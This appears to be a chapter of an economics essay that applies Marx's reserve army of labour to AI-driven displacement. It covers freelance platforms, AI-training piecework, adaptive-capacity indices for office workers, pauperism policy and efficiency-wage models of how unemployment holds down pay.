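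Piece rates fall as work gets faster. In 1861 John Bright's carpet firm brought in machinery that let the same labour produce 240 yards instead of 160, and proposed to cut the rate from 1½d. to 1d. a yard. The weavers would still have earned 240 pence, but the firm would have got 50% more carpet. The same cut was more dangerous for a homeworker, because nobody guaranteed her the extra work she needed to keep her earnings level.

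### Freelance writing, translation, design and coding

Online platforms have revived much of this arrangement for office work. On Upwork, a client describes a job, freelancers bid for it, and the winner receives a fixed price or an hourly rate. On Fiverr, freelancers advertise services at set prices. Nobody pays freelancers for the hours they spend bidding or waiting, and the platform takes a share, much as middlemen did in the clothing trade. Fiverr's marketplace revenue is 28.2 per cent of what its customers spend there.

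Demand for some kinds of freelance work fell within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* describes a study of 1.4 million listings posted between July 2021 and July 2023. Listings for easily automated work, mainly writing and coding, fell by 21 per cent relative to more manual jobs. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* reports smaller losses among freelancers in exposed occupations, whose contracts fell by 2 per cent and earnings by 5 per cent. The two results are compatible because an advertisement does not always lead to a contract, and a copywriter who loses one kind of job can bid for another.

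Translators lost income mainly because they received fewer orders. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cites research in which their earnings fell but their prices changed little. The University of Copenhagen's *AI creates new winners and losers in the labour market* reports an analysis of more than three million job posts, which found falling demand for translation, copywriting and simple programming. According to *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), the same analysis found the sharpest falls in short jobs.

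Experience and a good record seem to help freelancers win work that AI makes more valuable, but not keep work that AI replaces. In the first kind of work, which includes machine-learning programming, demand rose for skilled freelancers and fell for novices. In the second, Brookings reports especially large losses among experienced people.

By autumn 2026 both large platforms were losing business, while their remaining clients spent more.

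| Third quarter of 2026 | Upwork | Fiverr |
|---|---|---|
| Business in the quarter | Clients spent $914 million, down about 10% | Marketplace revenue was $55.4 million, down 24.7% |
| Spending per client | $5,418, up 8% | $373, up 12.9% |
| Larger jobs | Contracts of $100,000 or more rose 7% | Projects of $1,000 or more made up 16% of orders by value, against 15% a quarter earlier |

Upwork clients spent $112 million on freelancers with AI skills, 55 per cent more than a year earlier. Spending on all other work fell by about 15 per cent, from roughly $948 million to $802 million. These figures are based on the company's remarks to investors (Upwork, 2026) and the total of $1.02 billion for the same quarter of 2025 in Quartr's *Upwork (UPWK) Q3 2025 earnings summary* (2026).

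Edgeman (2026), in *Fiverr International Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*, reports that Fiverr lost a quarter of its active buyers in a year. Management mainly blamed the decline of small, cheap jobs, but also changes in online search that send the site fewer visitors. A customer who no longer finds Fiverr through a search engine may hire a designer elsewhere, so Fiverr's loss of buyers probably overstates the loss of freelance work. CTech (2026) reports that the weak areas in the previous quarter were basic copywriting, simple graphic design and entry-level programming, where customers were turning to AI tools.

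Spending records from client companies support the same conclusion. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses data from Ramp, the expense-management company where Stevens works, on firms that were buying freelance work through platforms in early 2022. By the second quarter of 2025, more than half of them bought none. Many would have stopped anyway over three years, since some jobs, such as designing a logo, may be needed only once. But the firms that had relied most on freelancers also increased their AI spending most. For each dollar they cut from platform work, they spent about three cents more on OpenAI and Anthropic products. Among firms that had relied on freelancers somewhat less, the figure was 30 cents. Both figures leave out other AI suppliers and the staff who run the systems, so the true cost of replacing a freelancer is higher.

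Some freelance work has held up. In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026) compared what people do in ChatGPT with what clients request on Upwork. Between early 2023 and early 2025, postings for content writing fell more than twice as fast as postings overall, while video and animation gained about a third relative to the rest of the marketplace. Of 63 categories, 43 fitted a pattern in which work people often do in ChatGPT lost share and other work gained it. The other 20 did not, so clients' use of AI is only part of the explanation. The researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both benefit from the idea that AI creates freelance work.

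### Faster work at lower prices

For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in mid-2025, 21 of whom used generative AI. One designer said that a logo that used to take three to five days now took at most 15 minutes with AI. Another said his fellow freelancers used to have an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than $5, but by 2025 people were charging $1 to $3. He blamed inexperienced newcomers first, then AI and ready-made templates.

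A designer who charges $2 instead of $5 must sell two and a half times as many logos to earn the same. AI lets her make that many, but she still has to find the customers, and some of them now make their own. One freelancer's client said "I can do this with AI, too" and offered her less, without having to try it first.

Hasan calls this an adoption bind. Each freelancer adopts AI to stay ahead of those it will replace, but the work loses value as rivals and clients use the same tools. Only three of the 30 interviewees described price pressure directly, and none said that using AI had lowered their own prices, so the interviews illustrate a mechanism but don't measure how common it is.

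These results undermine the assumption that displaced office workers can always fall back on irregular work. A company may replace a copywriter with an AI system in the same year that hundreds of small clients stop ordering copy from freelancers. Platforms had already divided office work into short, self-contained tasks, which are the easiest to hand to a language model.

### Paid work training and grading AI

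The companies that build AI models also buy irregular work. They pay people to write example answers, rank a model's replies, correct its code and draw up marking schemes for its output. Most of them buy this work through intermediaries. A recruit typically takes an unpaid test, joins a project and draws tasks from an online queue. When the queue is empty, she earns nothing, and the intermediary has no need to dismiss her.

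The low-paid work is largely done in poorer countries. Billy Perrigo reported in Time magazine in January 2023 that OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama, an outsourcing company, $12.50 an hour for people in Nairobi to label descriptions of violence and abuse. The workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Sama replied that its fee also covered premises, managers and other costs. These workers had shifts and monthly salaries, which makes them poor examples of pieceworkers, but their work was still insecure, as Sama ended the project eight months early.

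Remotasks, a platform owned by the American company Scale AI, was closer to home piecework. Rebecca Tan and Regine Cabato of the Washington Post reported in August 2023 that at least 10,000 people in the Philippines worked through it. Of the 36 workers they interviewed, 34 said the platform had delayed, reduced or cancelled payments for finished tasks. Scale AI said payment delays were rare. In March 2024, Remotasks closed its service in Kenya with a few days' notice.

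Unpaid time lowers effective hourly pay further. In 2018, before chatbots created most of today's demand, the International Labour Organization published a survey of 3,500 people in 75 countries who did small online tasks. They averaged $4.43 per paid hour, but for each of those hours they spent another 20 minutes looking for tasks and taking tests, which reduced their average to $3.31 an hour.

As models improved, AI companies began to seek specialists. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to build financial models for training its AI systems. That month Mercor, an American company that recruits such specialists, said that its 30,000 contractors averaged more than $85 an hour and that it paid out over $1.5 million a day. Those figures imply about 17,600 hours of work a day, or about 35 minutes per contractor. Many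 of the contractors must have had no work or only a few hours a week, like the shirt-makers on a warehouse's books.

Well-paid projects also end suddenly. In September 2025, Elon Musk's xAI dismissed about 500 people who trained its chatbot, a third of that team, while announcing that it would hire many more specialists. Two months later, according to press reports, Mercor closed a project for Meta that employed more than 5,000 people and offered them similar work at $16 an hour instead of $21.

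Official statistics have no separate category for AI trainers, so nobody knows how many have lost the kind of job they are now training AI to do.

Courts and investigators had established little about this work by the end of 2025. Several American contractors sued Scale AI, alleging that it had wrongly classified them as self-employed and paid them less than the minimum wage. The US Department of Labor began investigating the company's pay practices in 2024 and dropped the case in May 2025. In Kenya, the Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that the country's courts could hear claims against Meta from content moderators whom Sama had employed, but it did not decide the claims themselves. Those moderators did a different job, removing harmful posts, though some of the conditions were similar.

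### Contractors who do not belong to the group

A lawyer who grades legal answers at $85 an hour for 30 hours a week, 40 weeks a year, earns $102,000. Her work is irregular, but she is paid too well to belong to the stagnant group. If she gets only the average 35 minutes of work a day, she earns about $18,000 a year. She belongs to the group if that is her whole income, but not if she grades in the evenings after a regular job.

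Freelancing is too common among prosperous people to serve as a sign of distress. Upwork (2026) surveyed 2,400 skilled American office and professional workers and found that 38 per cent did some freelance work, up from 28 per cent a year earlier. Spending on Upwork's own platform fell over much the same period, so either these people find clients elsewhere or many of them freelance very little. Of the 30 Bangladeshis whom Hasan interviewed at the other end of the market, 25 were students, but 18 supported their families fully or in part.

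Of the stagnant group's traits, long hours fit modern piecework least well. The lace finisher worked 12 hours a day even in ordinary times, whereas people who train AI complain mainly of too few paid hours and lose time waiting at a screen. Unlike displaced hand-weavers, most freelancers do not come from declining trades. Some are beginners, and others left good jobs because they wanted to choose their hours. The comparison with home piecework is strongest for people who depend on the income, cannot predict it and have no regular job to return to.

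### Large families or new recruits

Marx's idea that large families would keep the stagnant group going was plausible for home piecework. The 1911 census of England and Wales found that unskilled labourers had larger families than professional men. Children in these trades also followed their parents into the work. They began finishing lace at six on average, and many started plaiting straw at four, in cottage "schools" that taught them nothing else.

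The explanation fails for platform work. American women now have about 1.6 children each, too few to replace their own generation, and freelance translators' children don't start translating in early childhood. New members include laid-off office workers and students in countries with too few office jobs. An online platform can draw on both groups at once, so a translator in Ohio competes directly with one in Dhaka.

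People may also stay in this work longer than they intend. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) argues that freelancers who depend on AI lose skill in two ways. Their knowledge earns them less, and the need to earn quickly keeps them from learning anything in depth. A copywriter who spends two years correcting AI drafts may find it harder to get a regular writing job than one who was laid off last month. The argument is reasonable, though an employer could equally value experience of correcting AI output.

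Finding recruits is therefore unlikely to be the difficulty. The group will shrink if employers and clients stop buying irregular work from people.

### Whether anyone will still buy the work

Home piecework is a mixed precedent. Marx expected machinery to destroy it. Homeworkers bought their own sewing machines, but manufacturers produced so many that they rented out the surplus by the week, and large firms bought older models at very low prices. The Factory Acts hastened the process. Marx wrote that such trades would "go to the wall" once the law limited hours and child labour, because cheap labour was all they had to compete with. But more than 40 years later, badly paid work done at home was still so common that Parliament set up boards in 1909 to fix minimum rates in lace finishing, tailoring and two other trades.

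Low pay can keep old methods in use. Liu (2025), in *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?*, applies this to AI and argues that displaced people will work so cheaply that companies have less reason to buy costly machines. The argument held for sewing machines, which were expensive and still needed an operator. It is weaker for language models, which cost little and which clients can often use without hiring anyone. If Stevens's estimate of three cents per dollar is roughly right, a freelancer cannot compete on price for a task that AI does adequately, and few people in rich countries could compete even at 30 cents.

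The irregular work that remains will mostly be work that people do better than AI. One developer told Hasan that clients often build 60 to 70 per cent of a piece of software with AI, get stuck, and then need a fairly senior programmer. Chin and colleagues found that AI-related hourly contracts on Upwork involved about 41 per cent more hours in their first 90 days than comparable work, while advertised hourly rates were only 1.5 per cent higher. These contracts are steadier than the small jobs they replace, so they could move some freelancers out of the stagnant group and leave others with no orders.

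The work of training AI has a different weakness, because it becomes unnecessary when it succeeds. Varsha Bansal reported in Wired in September 2025 that GlobalLogic, a contractor that graded answers for Google's AI products, had dismissed more than 200 graders. Internal documents suggested the company was using graders' work to train a system that would grade answers automatically. In mathematics and programming, software can already check many answers without human help.

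New fields can replace the old ones for a time. If AI companies began work on five new fields a year and each needed 10,000 trainers for two years, 100,000 people would have such work at any time. If models learned each field in six months, the number would fall to 25,000, even though as many people would be hired each year. The work would last longest where there is no agreed right answer, or where laws, products and tastes keep changing.

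Regulation could improve these jobs but reduce their number. If courts required intermediaries to pay for waiting time, keeping 30,000 people on the books for 35 minutes' work a day would become very expensive, and companies would probably give more hours to fewer people. Marx noted a similar effect in some trades, where the Factory Acts' limits on hours spread the work more evenly over the year.

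AI systems may also become buyers of irregular work. In autumn 2026 Upwork began testing a service that lets an AI agent hire a freelancer who is online and ready to start at once. Spending on jobs that began through Upwork's connection to AI tools, launched only in August, grew by more than 150 per cent between September and October. An agent that cannot settle a point of tax law could pay an accountant for 20 minutes' work. For this to be possible at any hour, many accountants would have to wait unpaid for each one who was working.

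## Pauperism: people who leave work without an adequate income

A freelancer whose orders have stopped, or a laid-off clerk who has given up looking for work, falls into pauperism if she has nothing to live on but relief, meaning means-tested benefits or charity. Marx called pauperism "the hospital of the active labour-army" and the "dead weight" of the reserve army. His three kinds of pauper differ largely in whether they can return to work, as some hospital patients do, or remain on relief, as "dead weight" implies.

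### Paupers who can work, and pauper children

Marx's first kind of pauper is able to work but cannot find a job. When a crisis hit London in 1866, pauperism there rose by 19.5 per cent in a year. The closest match today is a jobless person whose unemployment insurance has run out and who lives on means-tested benefits while applying for work. In Britain she would claim Universal Credit. The United States offers much less. A healthy adult without children can usually draw food stamps for only three months in three years unless she works or trains for about 20 hours a week. Many Americans in this position live on help from relatives, so they are left out of counts of people on public relief.

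In Marx's account, employers take these people back when trade revives. An employer is less likely to take back a clerk it replaced with an AI system during a recession, because the system will still be doing her job when customers return.

Marx's second kind, orphans and pauper children, has no real equivalent today as a supply of labour, since employers can no longer hire young children when business is good. But a parent's job loss can still harm children's prospects. In *The Intergenerational Effects of Worker Displacement* (2008), Philip Oreopoulos, Marianne Page and Ann Huff Stevens compared Canadian children whose fathers had lost jobs when firms closed with similar children whose fathers had not. As adults, the children of displaced fathers earned about 9 per cent less and were more likely to claim social assistance. Children from the poorest families accounted for most of the difference.

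### Narrow skills and old age

The third kind is the most relevant to displaced office workers. In it, Marx first lists people who fail through "incapacity for adaptation, due to the division of labour". He means that their work made them unable to adapt, since someone who has spent thirty years on one step in making one product has had no chance to learn anything else.

Modern evidence suggests that this can happen to well-paid specialists too. Papanikolaou (2025), in *Discussion of "AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers"*, describes his study with three colleagues of American workers' earnings between 1980 and 2010. Technology that replaced routine work lowered the earnings of people already in the affected jobs, whatever their age. Technology that increased demand for an occupation helped newcomers but lowered the earnings of many people already in it. The losses were largest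 among older workers and those who earned more than others in the same occupation and industry, often because they lost their jobs and had to accept much lower pay elsewhere. Papanikolaou infers that their high pay had depended on skills of little use in other occupations.

A specialist whose pay falls from $100,000 to $70,000 has failed to adapt in Marx's sense but is far from pauperism. She would become a pauper only if she also failed to find any adequate job and had nothing else to live on.

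### An index of adaptive capacity

The nearest thing to a measure of Marx's "incapacity for adaptation" comes from two economists who do not mention Marx. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, score 356 occupations, covering 95.9 per cent of the US workforce, on how well their workers could cope with losing their jobs. The index has four components:

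- savings: the typical worker's wealth, leaving out homes, businesses and vehicles and subtracting unsecured debt
- age: the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score
- local opportunities: how densely jobs of all kinds are concentrated where the occupation's workers are
- transferable skills: how closely the occupation's skills and activities resemble those of other occupations

Savings enter on a logarithmic scale, so a rise from $1,000 to $10,000 counts as much as one from $10,000 to $100,000. Transferability is an average of the occupation's similarity to every other occupation, with more weight on large and growing ones:

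- transferability = sum of (jobs × (1 + projected growth) × similarity) ÷ sum of (jobs × (1 + projected growth))

Suppose a clerk could move only into other office work or care work. Other office work has 3 million jobs, a similarity of 0.9 to her current job and a projected decline of 10 per cent. Care work has 1 million jobs, a similarity of 0.5 and projected growth of 20 per cent. Her transferability is the average similarity weighted by projected jobs, (2.7 × 0.9 + 1.2 × 0.5) ÷ (2.7 + 1.2), or 0.78. If AI eliminated the other office jobs as well, it would fall to 0.5. The index can therefore give a good score to an occupation that mostly resembles others at risk.

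Manning and Aguirre then measure how many standard deviations each occupation is from the average on each component, and weight the four results equally. They rank the occupations by the result, so a score of 30 per cent means that an occupation's average worker is better placed than 30 per cent of American workers.

Only the skills component corresponds to Marx's phrase about adaptation. The age component corresponds to his "people who have passed the normal age of the labourer". Savings do not make workers more adaptable, but they give them more time to look for work. Most of the studies that Manning and Aguirre review find that severance pay or longer unemployment insurance does little for wages in the next job. In one, severance worth two months' earnings let people search longer but did not significantly raise their pay.

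Equal weights are a particular problem for predicting who will become a pauper. An occupation whose workers have unusually narrow skills but average savings can get the same score as one whose workers have average skills but unusually low savings. The first group may find it harder to get work, while the second will run out of money sooner. Papanikolaou, commenting on an earlier draft, also questioned the weights and suggested including housing, the main form of saving for many households. A clerk who has paid off her mortgage can live on much less than one who rents.

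### Who is both exposed and poorly placed

Manning and Aguirre count 37.1 million workers in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI, where AI could affect at least 46 per cent of the tasks in each occupation. Of these workers, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity, and 6.1 million, or 4.2 per cent of the workforce studied, are in occupations that rank in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity.

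Another version of the paper puts this last group at 3.3 million.

| | Chapter abstract | January 2026 working paper |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations covered | 300 | 356 |
| Highly exposed workers | 34.7 million | 37.1 million |
| With above-median capacity | 23.9 million | 26.5 million |
| In between | 7.5 million | 4.5 million |
| With low capacity | 3.3 million | 6.1 million |

The larger figure is probably the later one. The smaller one comes from the abstract of Manning and Aguirre's chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI*. That book was still forthcoming when their working paper appeared, but the abstract covers fewer occupations and seems to be left over from a 2025 draft.

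Wider coverage cannot explain the whole change, because the number of workers with low capacity rose by 2.8 million while the number of exposed workers rose by only 2.4 million. The group in between shrank by 3 million. If both versions define low capacity the same way, some large occupations must have moved from just above the threshold to just below it. The 2.5 million general office clerks score 22 per cent in the working paper, so a slightly higher score would have cut the low-capacity total to 3.6 million.

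Ten occupations make up the 6.1 million, and four of them account for about 90 per cent: general office clerks, secretaries and administrative assistants, medical secretaries, and insurance sales agents. The other six include the interviewers who decide whether applicants qualify for government assistance. Insurance claims clerks, receptionists, translators and tax preparers score 29 or 30 per cent and narrowly miss the group. Including them would raise the total to 7.4 million.

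About 86 per cent of the 6.1 million are women, according to *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The group makes up the largest share of workers in college towns and state capitals such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Springfield, Illinois, where universities and government offices employ many clerks. Its share is no more than 6.9 per cent in any area, compared with 3.9 per cent nationally.

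The finding that most exposed workers are well placed depends heavily on their savings. Across occupations, AI exposure has a correlation of 0.59 with savings but only 0.23 with transferable skills. Many exposed professionals could therefore afford a long job search but might not be able to do other work.

None of these figures is a forecast of job losses or pauperism. The index measures the risk that losing a job would be costly, and exposure does not show who will lose one. The index also scores occupations rather than individuals. In an example from Manning and colleagues, a 30-year-old computer network architect in San Francisco who has worked in several industries gets the same high score as a 56-year-old in the same occupation who has spent a whole career at one small company in a smaller market. They add that most of the evidence behind the index comes from local layoffs, and that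 the index may be a poorer guide if AI affects many related occupations at once.

### From long unemployment to leaving the labour force

Older workers are the most likely to go from a layoff to permanent joblessness. In *Are the Careers of Older Workers Being Cut Short by AI?*, Sanzenbacher (2026) distinguishes those who lose their jobs from those who leave early rather than learn a new technology. Using the US household survey, he found that workers aged 55 and over in occupations highly exposed to AI had become more likely to leave work since ChatGPT's release. The increase was more than 25 per cent for computer programmers and about 2 per cent for painters, according to InvestmentNews' *AI may be nudging some older workers into early retirement, study finds* (2026).

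These are proportional increases from different starting points. If 4 in 1,000 programmers used to leave work each month, a 25 per cent rise would make that 5. If 10 in 1,000 painters did, a 2 per cent rise would make it 10.2. Older workers still leave many AI-exposed jobs at lower rates than physical jobs, and Sanzenbacher does not claim to have proved that AI caused the change. AARP, the American organisation for older people, reports that AI could eventually lengthen careers by relieving older staff of tedious work.

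The increase was mainly in unemployment rather than retirement, according to The Next Web's *AI is ending older workers' careers early*. Most of the additional leavers therefore entered the floating group. Their searches may be long. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that workers aged 35 and over are the hardest hit and that finding a job takes about five weeks longer. In an older study that Manning and Aguirre cite, Americans aged 55 to 64 who had lost a job were 16 percentage points less likely to be working again than those aged 35 to 44. In another, employment among workers aged 51 to 65 was still 3.4 points lower four years after a mass layoff, while those under 50 had almost fully recovered.

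Laid-off older workers often run out of money before their pension begins. Suppose a claims clerk loses her $50,000 job on her 58th birthday. She spends $2,800 a month and has $15,000 in savings. Unemployment insurance pays her about $2,100 a month for six months, and her savings then last just under four months more. She cannot claim Social Security, the American state pension, until she is 62, so she needs about $106,000 to cover the remaining 38 months. If she had been laid off at 61½, her insurance would have lasted until her pension started. But claiming at 62 instead of 67 reduces the pension by 30 per cent for life. A full pension of $1,900 a month would become $1,330, barely above the 2025 federal poverty line for one person. Sanzenbacher, in *AI May Force These Workers to Retire Earlier Than Planned*, warns that older workers also face possible cuts to Social Security itself.

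Poor health can end a job search sooner, and losing a job can make health worse. In *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009), Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter found that death rates among long-serving Pennsylvanian men were 50 to 100 per cent higher than expected in the year after they lost their jobs, and still 10 to 15 per cent higher twenty years later. Another study cited by Manning and Aguirre found lasting symptoms of depression after job loss among older workers with below-median wealth.

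Disability benefits can then turn a long spell of unemployment into a permanent exit from the labour force. David Autor and Mark Duggan, in *The Rise in the Disability Rolls and the Decline in Unemployment* (2003), estimated that after 1984 easier access to benefits, more generous payments and weaker demand for unskilled labour together made displaced high-school dropouts twice as likely to leave the labour force. These exits lowered the official unemployment rate by half a percentage point, although the people leaving had not found work. Applicants also have a reason not to work while they wait for a decision, because earning much would undermine their claim.

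This route is harder for office staff. A clerk with a bad back can work at a desk but not in a warehouse, so when office jobs disappear her condition starts to keep her out of work. American law may still treat her as fit because she can do her old job. In *Barnhart v. Thomas* (2003), the Supreme Court accepted that officials could refuse disability benefit to Pauline Thomas, a lift operator who claimed it after her job was abolished, because she could still operate a lift. They did not have to ask whether any such jobs were left.

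### Savings, pensions and partners

Two people can leave work for the same reason and end up in different categories. Suppose that two years after her layoff, the 58-year-old clerk has stopped applying for jobs:

| What she lives on | Would she take a job? | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Her savings or her husband's salary | Yes | Latent group |
| An adequate pension | No | Outside the reserve army |
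| Food stamps and a charity's help with rent | Either | Pauperism |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) reports that 15.7 per cent of long-serving displaced workers were outside the labour force in January 2026. These workers could include all three, so the figure does not measure pauperism.

Savings can protect people temporarily. In research that Manning and Aguirre cite, Danish households cut their spending after a layoff by 30 per cent of the income they lost, and cash and other liquid savings accounted for half of what they did to protect themselves. Someone who lives on savings for two years may be a pauper in the third. Means tests can require people to spend down their savings before they claim benefits. In Britain, a person with more than £16,000 in savings cannot claim Universal Credit. In the United States, a single person with more than $2,000 in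 countable assets cannot claim Supplemental Security Income, the means-tested benefit for poor people who are old, blind or disabled.

A partner's salary can last much longer, which matters because so many of the 6.1 million are women. The index does not include this income, so a secretary married to a surgeon gets the same score as one who lives alone. But the salary can end suddenly through death, divorce or the partner's layoff. Marx's third kind of pauper includes widows, who could become paupers without any change in their own ability to work.

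### How policy sets the number of paupers

Under the English Poor Law of 1834, a pauper had to live worse than the poorest independent labourer, a principle called less eligibility. Officials could offer able-bodied applicants nothing but the workhouse, assuming that only the destitute would accept. Marx thought the official count of paupers missed many who stayed away, and cited a rise in deaths by starvation in London as evidence.

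Officials could also reduce the count of paupers directly. In the 1870s they campaigned against relief outside the workhouse, and the number of people receiving it fell by about a third between 1871 and 1876, according to the economic historian George Boyer. Poverty had not fallen nearly as much. Many of those refused relief turned to relatives or charities, or went without.

Old-age pensions also reduced the count of paupers, but by a kinder method. From 1909, most poor people over 70 could draw up to 5 shillings a week from the state without applying to the poor-law authorities. The number of people over 70 on relief outside the workhouse fell from about 168,000 in 1906 to fewer than 9,000 in 1913. They were no better able to work than before, and not all of them had enough to live on, since the social researcher Seebohm Rowntree had put the minimum cost of living for one person at 7 shillings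 a week. A modern count should therefore treat someone as having escaped pauperism only if they have left the pauper list and have enough to live on.

| Policy | Who qualifies | Effect on pauperism |
|---|---|---|
| Victorian poor law | Destitute people who accept its conditions | Harsher conditions shorten the list but leave people poor |
| Unemployment insurance | People recently laid off from insured jobs | Delays it, usually by six months or less in the US |
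| Disability insurance | Insured people whom officials judge unfit for work | Prevents it if payments are adequate; people refused may fall into it |
| Basic income | Everyone, in or out of work | Prevents it if payments are adequate |

These policies also differ in who pays for them. Marx counted pauperism among the incidental expenses of capitalist production and said that capitalists shifted most of these expenses on to workers and the lower middle class. American unemployment insurance shifts some of the cost back to employers, because a company that lays off more people generally pays a higher rate of tax. Its tax rate doesn't rise if the same people later need food stamps. An insurer that replaces its clerks with AI therefore pays part of the cost of supporting them when they are newly unemployed, but very little once they are paupers.

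A basic income, a regular payment to everyone without a means test or a duty to look for work, would break the link between joblessness and relief if it were enough to live on. Eva Vivalt and colleagues, in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), studied 1,000 low-income Americans who received $1,000 a month for three years. Compared with a group that received $50 a month, they were 2 percentage points less likely to work and worked about 1.3 hours less a week. The payment came to $12,000 a year, well below the 2025 poverty line of $15,650, so someone with no other income would still have needed relief. Paying $15,650 to each of about 270 million American adults would cost some $4.2 trillion a year before taxes recovered any of it. Guaranteeing an income only to people without one would cost far less, but it would require a means test.

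Someone with an adequate guaranteed income could be out of work for the rest of her life without being a pauper, though she may have other problems. In *The AI jobs crisis is a retirement crisis arriving decades early*, Hills (2026) uses studies of retirees to examine what happens to people who stop working but have enough money. Manning and colleagues note that their index leaves out the meaning and identity people lose with their jobs.

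## How unemployed workers and AI hold wages down

Unemployed workers hold down the pay of employed ones, because an employer who can easily replace a clerk has less reason to give her a rise. Marx went further and wrote that the general movements of wages are "exclusively regulated" by the growth and shrinkage of the reserve army. In his theory, wages depend on the proportion of workers in reserve, not the number. If a country of 10 million workers with 500,000 in reserve grows to 20 million with 1 million in reserve, wages should stay where they were. If the reserve grows to 2 million instead, they should fall.

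Marx was describing wages in general, and accepted that pay in one booming trade can rise until workers move in from other trades. In the colonies, he wrote, circumstances sometimes prevented a reserve army from forming, and employers then stopped respecting supply and demand and tried to hold labour down through force and state interference.

"Exclusively" is too strong, since unions, minimum-wage laws and the productivity of labour also affect pay. The weaker claim that high unemployment lowers wages is more plausible, but economists have disagreed about how it could do so.

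### The objection that the pool should empty itself

In a 1961 address, the American economist Paul Samuelson called the reserve army the "Achilles' heel" of Marx's theory of how income is divided. He objected that unemployed people can lower wages only by taking jobs, which shrinks the reserve army.

Suppose 1,000 people in a town want clerical work. Employers offer 950 jobs at $200 a day and would offer 1,000 at $190. The 50 people without jobs offer to work for less, the wage falls to $190, and employers hire them all. Nobody is then left to bid the wage lower, so even if a clerk could survive on $80 a day, competition from unemployed people would not bring her pay close to that. The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard argued similarly in *The Marxian System, II* that a reserve army that lowers wages must eventually disappear.

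Marx could reply that machinery keeps refilling the pool of unemployed workers. If employers displace another 50 clerks every year, somebody will always bid for the remaining jobs. Samuelson considered this reply too vague. He thought competition turns better machinery into higher real wages unless the machinery saves so much labour that profit rates rise immensely. Marx, however, expected profit rates to fall. Samuelson added that Marx had failed to appreciate how greatly new techniques had raised real wages in western Europe.

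The objection holds in a market where employers hire whoever will work for the lowest wage. But most countries have unemployed people even in good years. Many of them would work for slightly less than the going wage, and employers still do not hire them.

### Why employers turn down cheaper applicants

Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, explain this by the difficulty of checking how hard people work. If a worker could immediately get an identical job, she would lose nothing by being dismissed and could safely do as little as possible. Each employer therefore pays a little more than the others to make its jobs worth keeping. When they all do this, no firm's jobs are better than another's, but wages are higher, so firms employ fewer people. Because some people are now unemployed, a worker who loses her job has to wait for another, and fear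 of that wait makes her work.

An unemployed person may offer to do the same job for less, but the employer has no reason to believe that she would work hard at the lower wage. Such offers therefore do not eliminate unemployment. Unemployed people hold wages down without taking anybody's job, because employed workers can see how hard it would be to find another job if they were dismissed.

The lowest wage at which people will put in the effort is given by:

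- w ≥ b + e + (a + s + r)e/q

The figures below are invented for a claims clerk, with everything measured by the month.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| w | Wage | To be found |
| b | Income while unemployed | $2,100 |
| e | Effort, as the money that would just make up for it | $500 |
| a | Job-finding rate: an unemployed person's chance of getting a job | 25% |
| s | Separation rate: a worker's chance of losing the job for reasons other than shirking | 2% |
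| r | Discount rate: how much less the worker values money that comes a month later | 1% |
| q | Chance that the employer catches a worker who is shirking | 10% |

Each month in work is worth w − e − b more to the clerk than a month unemployed. This advantage is temporary because she might lose the job anyway or, if dismissed, soon find another, so its total value to her is (w − e − b) ÷ (a + s + r). Shirking saves her e a month but carries a risk q of losing that total. She will work if q times the total is at least e, which rearranges to the condition above.

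With these figures, the wage must be at least $2,100 + $500 + (0.28 × $500 ÷ 0.1), or $4,000. At that wage the job is worth $5,000 more to her than unemployment, so a 10 per cent risk of losing it exactly offsets the $500 she would save by shirking.

| Change | Lowest monthly wage |
|---|---|
| None | $4,000 |
| Finding a job takes eight months on average instead of four (a = 12.5%) | $3,375 |
| The employer is twice as likely to catch shirking (q = 20%) | $3,300 |
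| Both | $2,988 |

When unemployed workers take longer to find jobs, dismissal hurts more, so employers can pay less and still get the work done. Closer monitoring also lowers the wage, because shirkers lose their jobs sooner. More generous unemployment insurance raises the wage by a dollar for each extra dollar of benefits.

The model also supports Marx's emphasis on proportions. When as many people find jobs each month as lose them, the job-finding and separation rates determine the unemployment rate. It is 7.4 per cent in the original example and 13.8 per cent when job searches take twice as long. In the model, the wage needed to prevent shirking rises without limit as unemployment approaches zero, so the economy it describes can never employ everyone.

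Actual wages respond to unemployment less than this example suggests. In *The Wage Curve* (1994), David Blanchflower and Andrew Oswald compared regions within about a dozen countries and found that pay was typically about 1 per cent lower where unemployment was a tenth higher (5.5 per cent rather than 5, for example). By that rule, a rise in unemployment from 7.4 to 13.8 per cent would lower pay by about 6 per cent, compared with 16 per cent in the example.

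Shapiro and Stiglitz did not think this was the main source of unemployment, and thought it mattered most in low-paid manual work. They assume that all workers are identical and that dismissal does not damage a worker's reputation. But an accountant may work hard to protect her reputation even when jobs are plentiful. She may also lose her seniority and the benefit of knowing her firm's systems if she has to leave, so her employer relies less on the threat of unemployment to keep her working hard.

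The prospect of insecure work, like that of unemployment, can make people want to keep their jobs. *A Theory of Two-Tier Labor Markets in Agrarian Economies* (Mukesh Eswaran and Ashok Kotwal, 1985) describes farms that employ some labourers permanently and others by the day. Permanent labourers keep working because they fear that they may end up among the day labourers if they shirk. The prospect of unpredictable piecework could have the same effect on office workers. The stagnant group can therefore restrain the pay of regular staff even when official unemployment is low.

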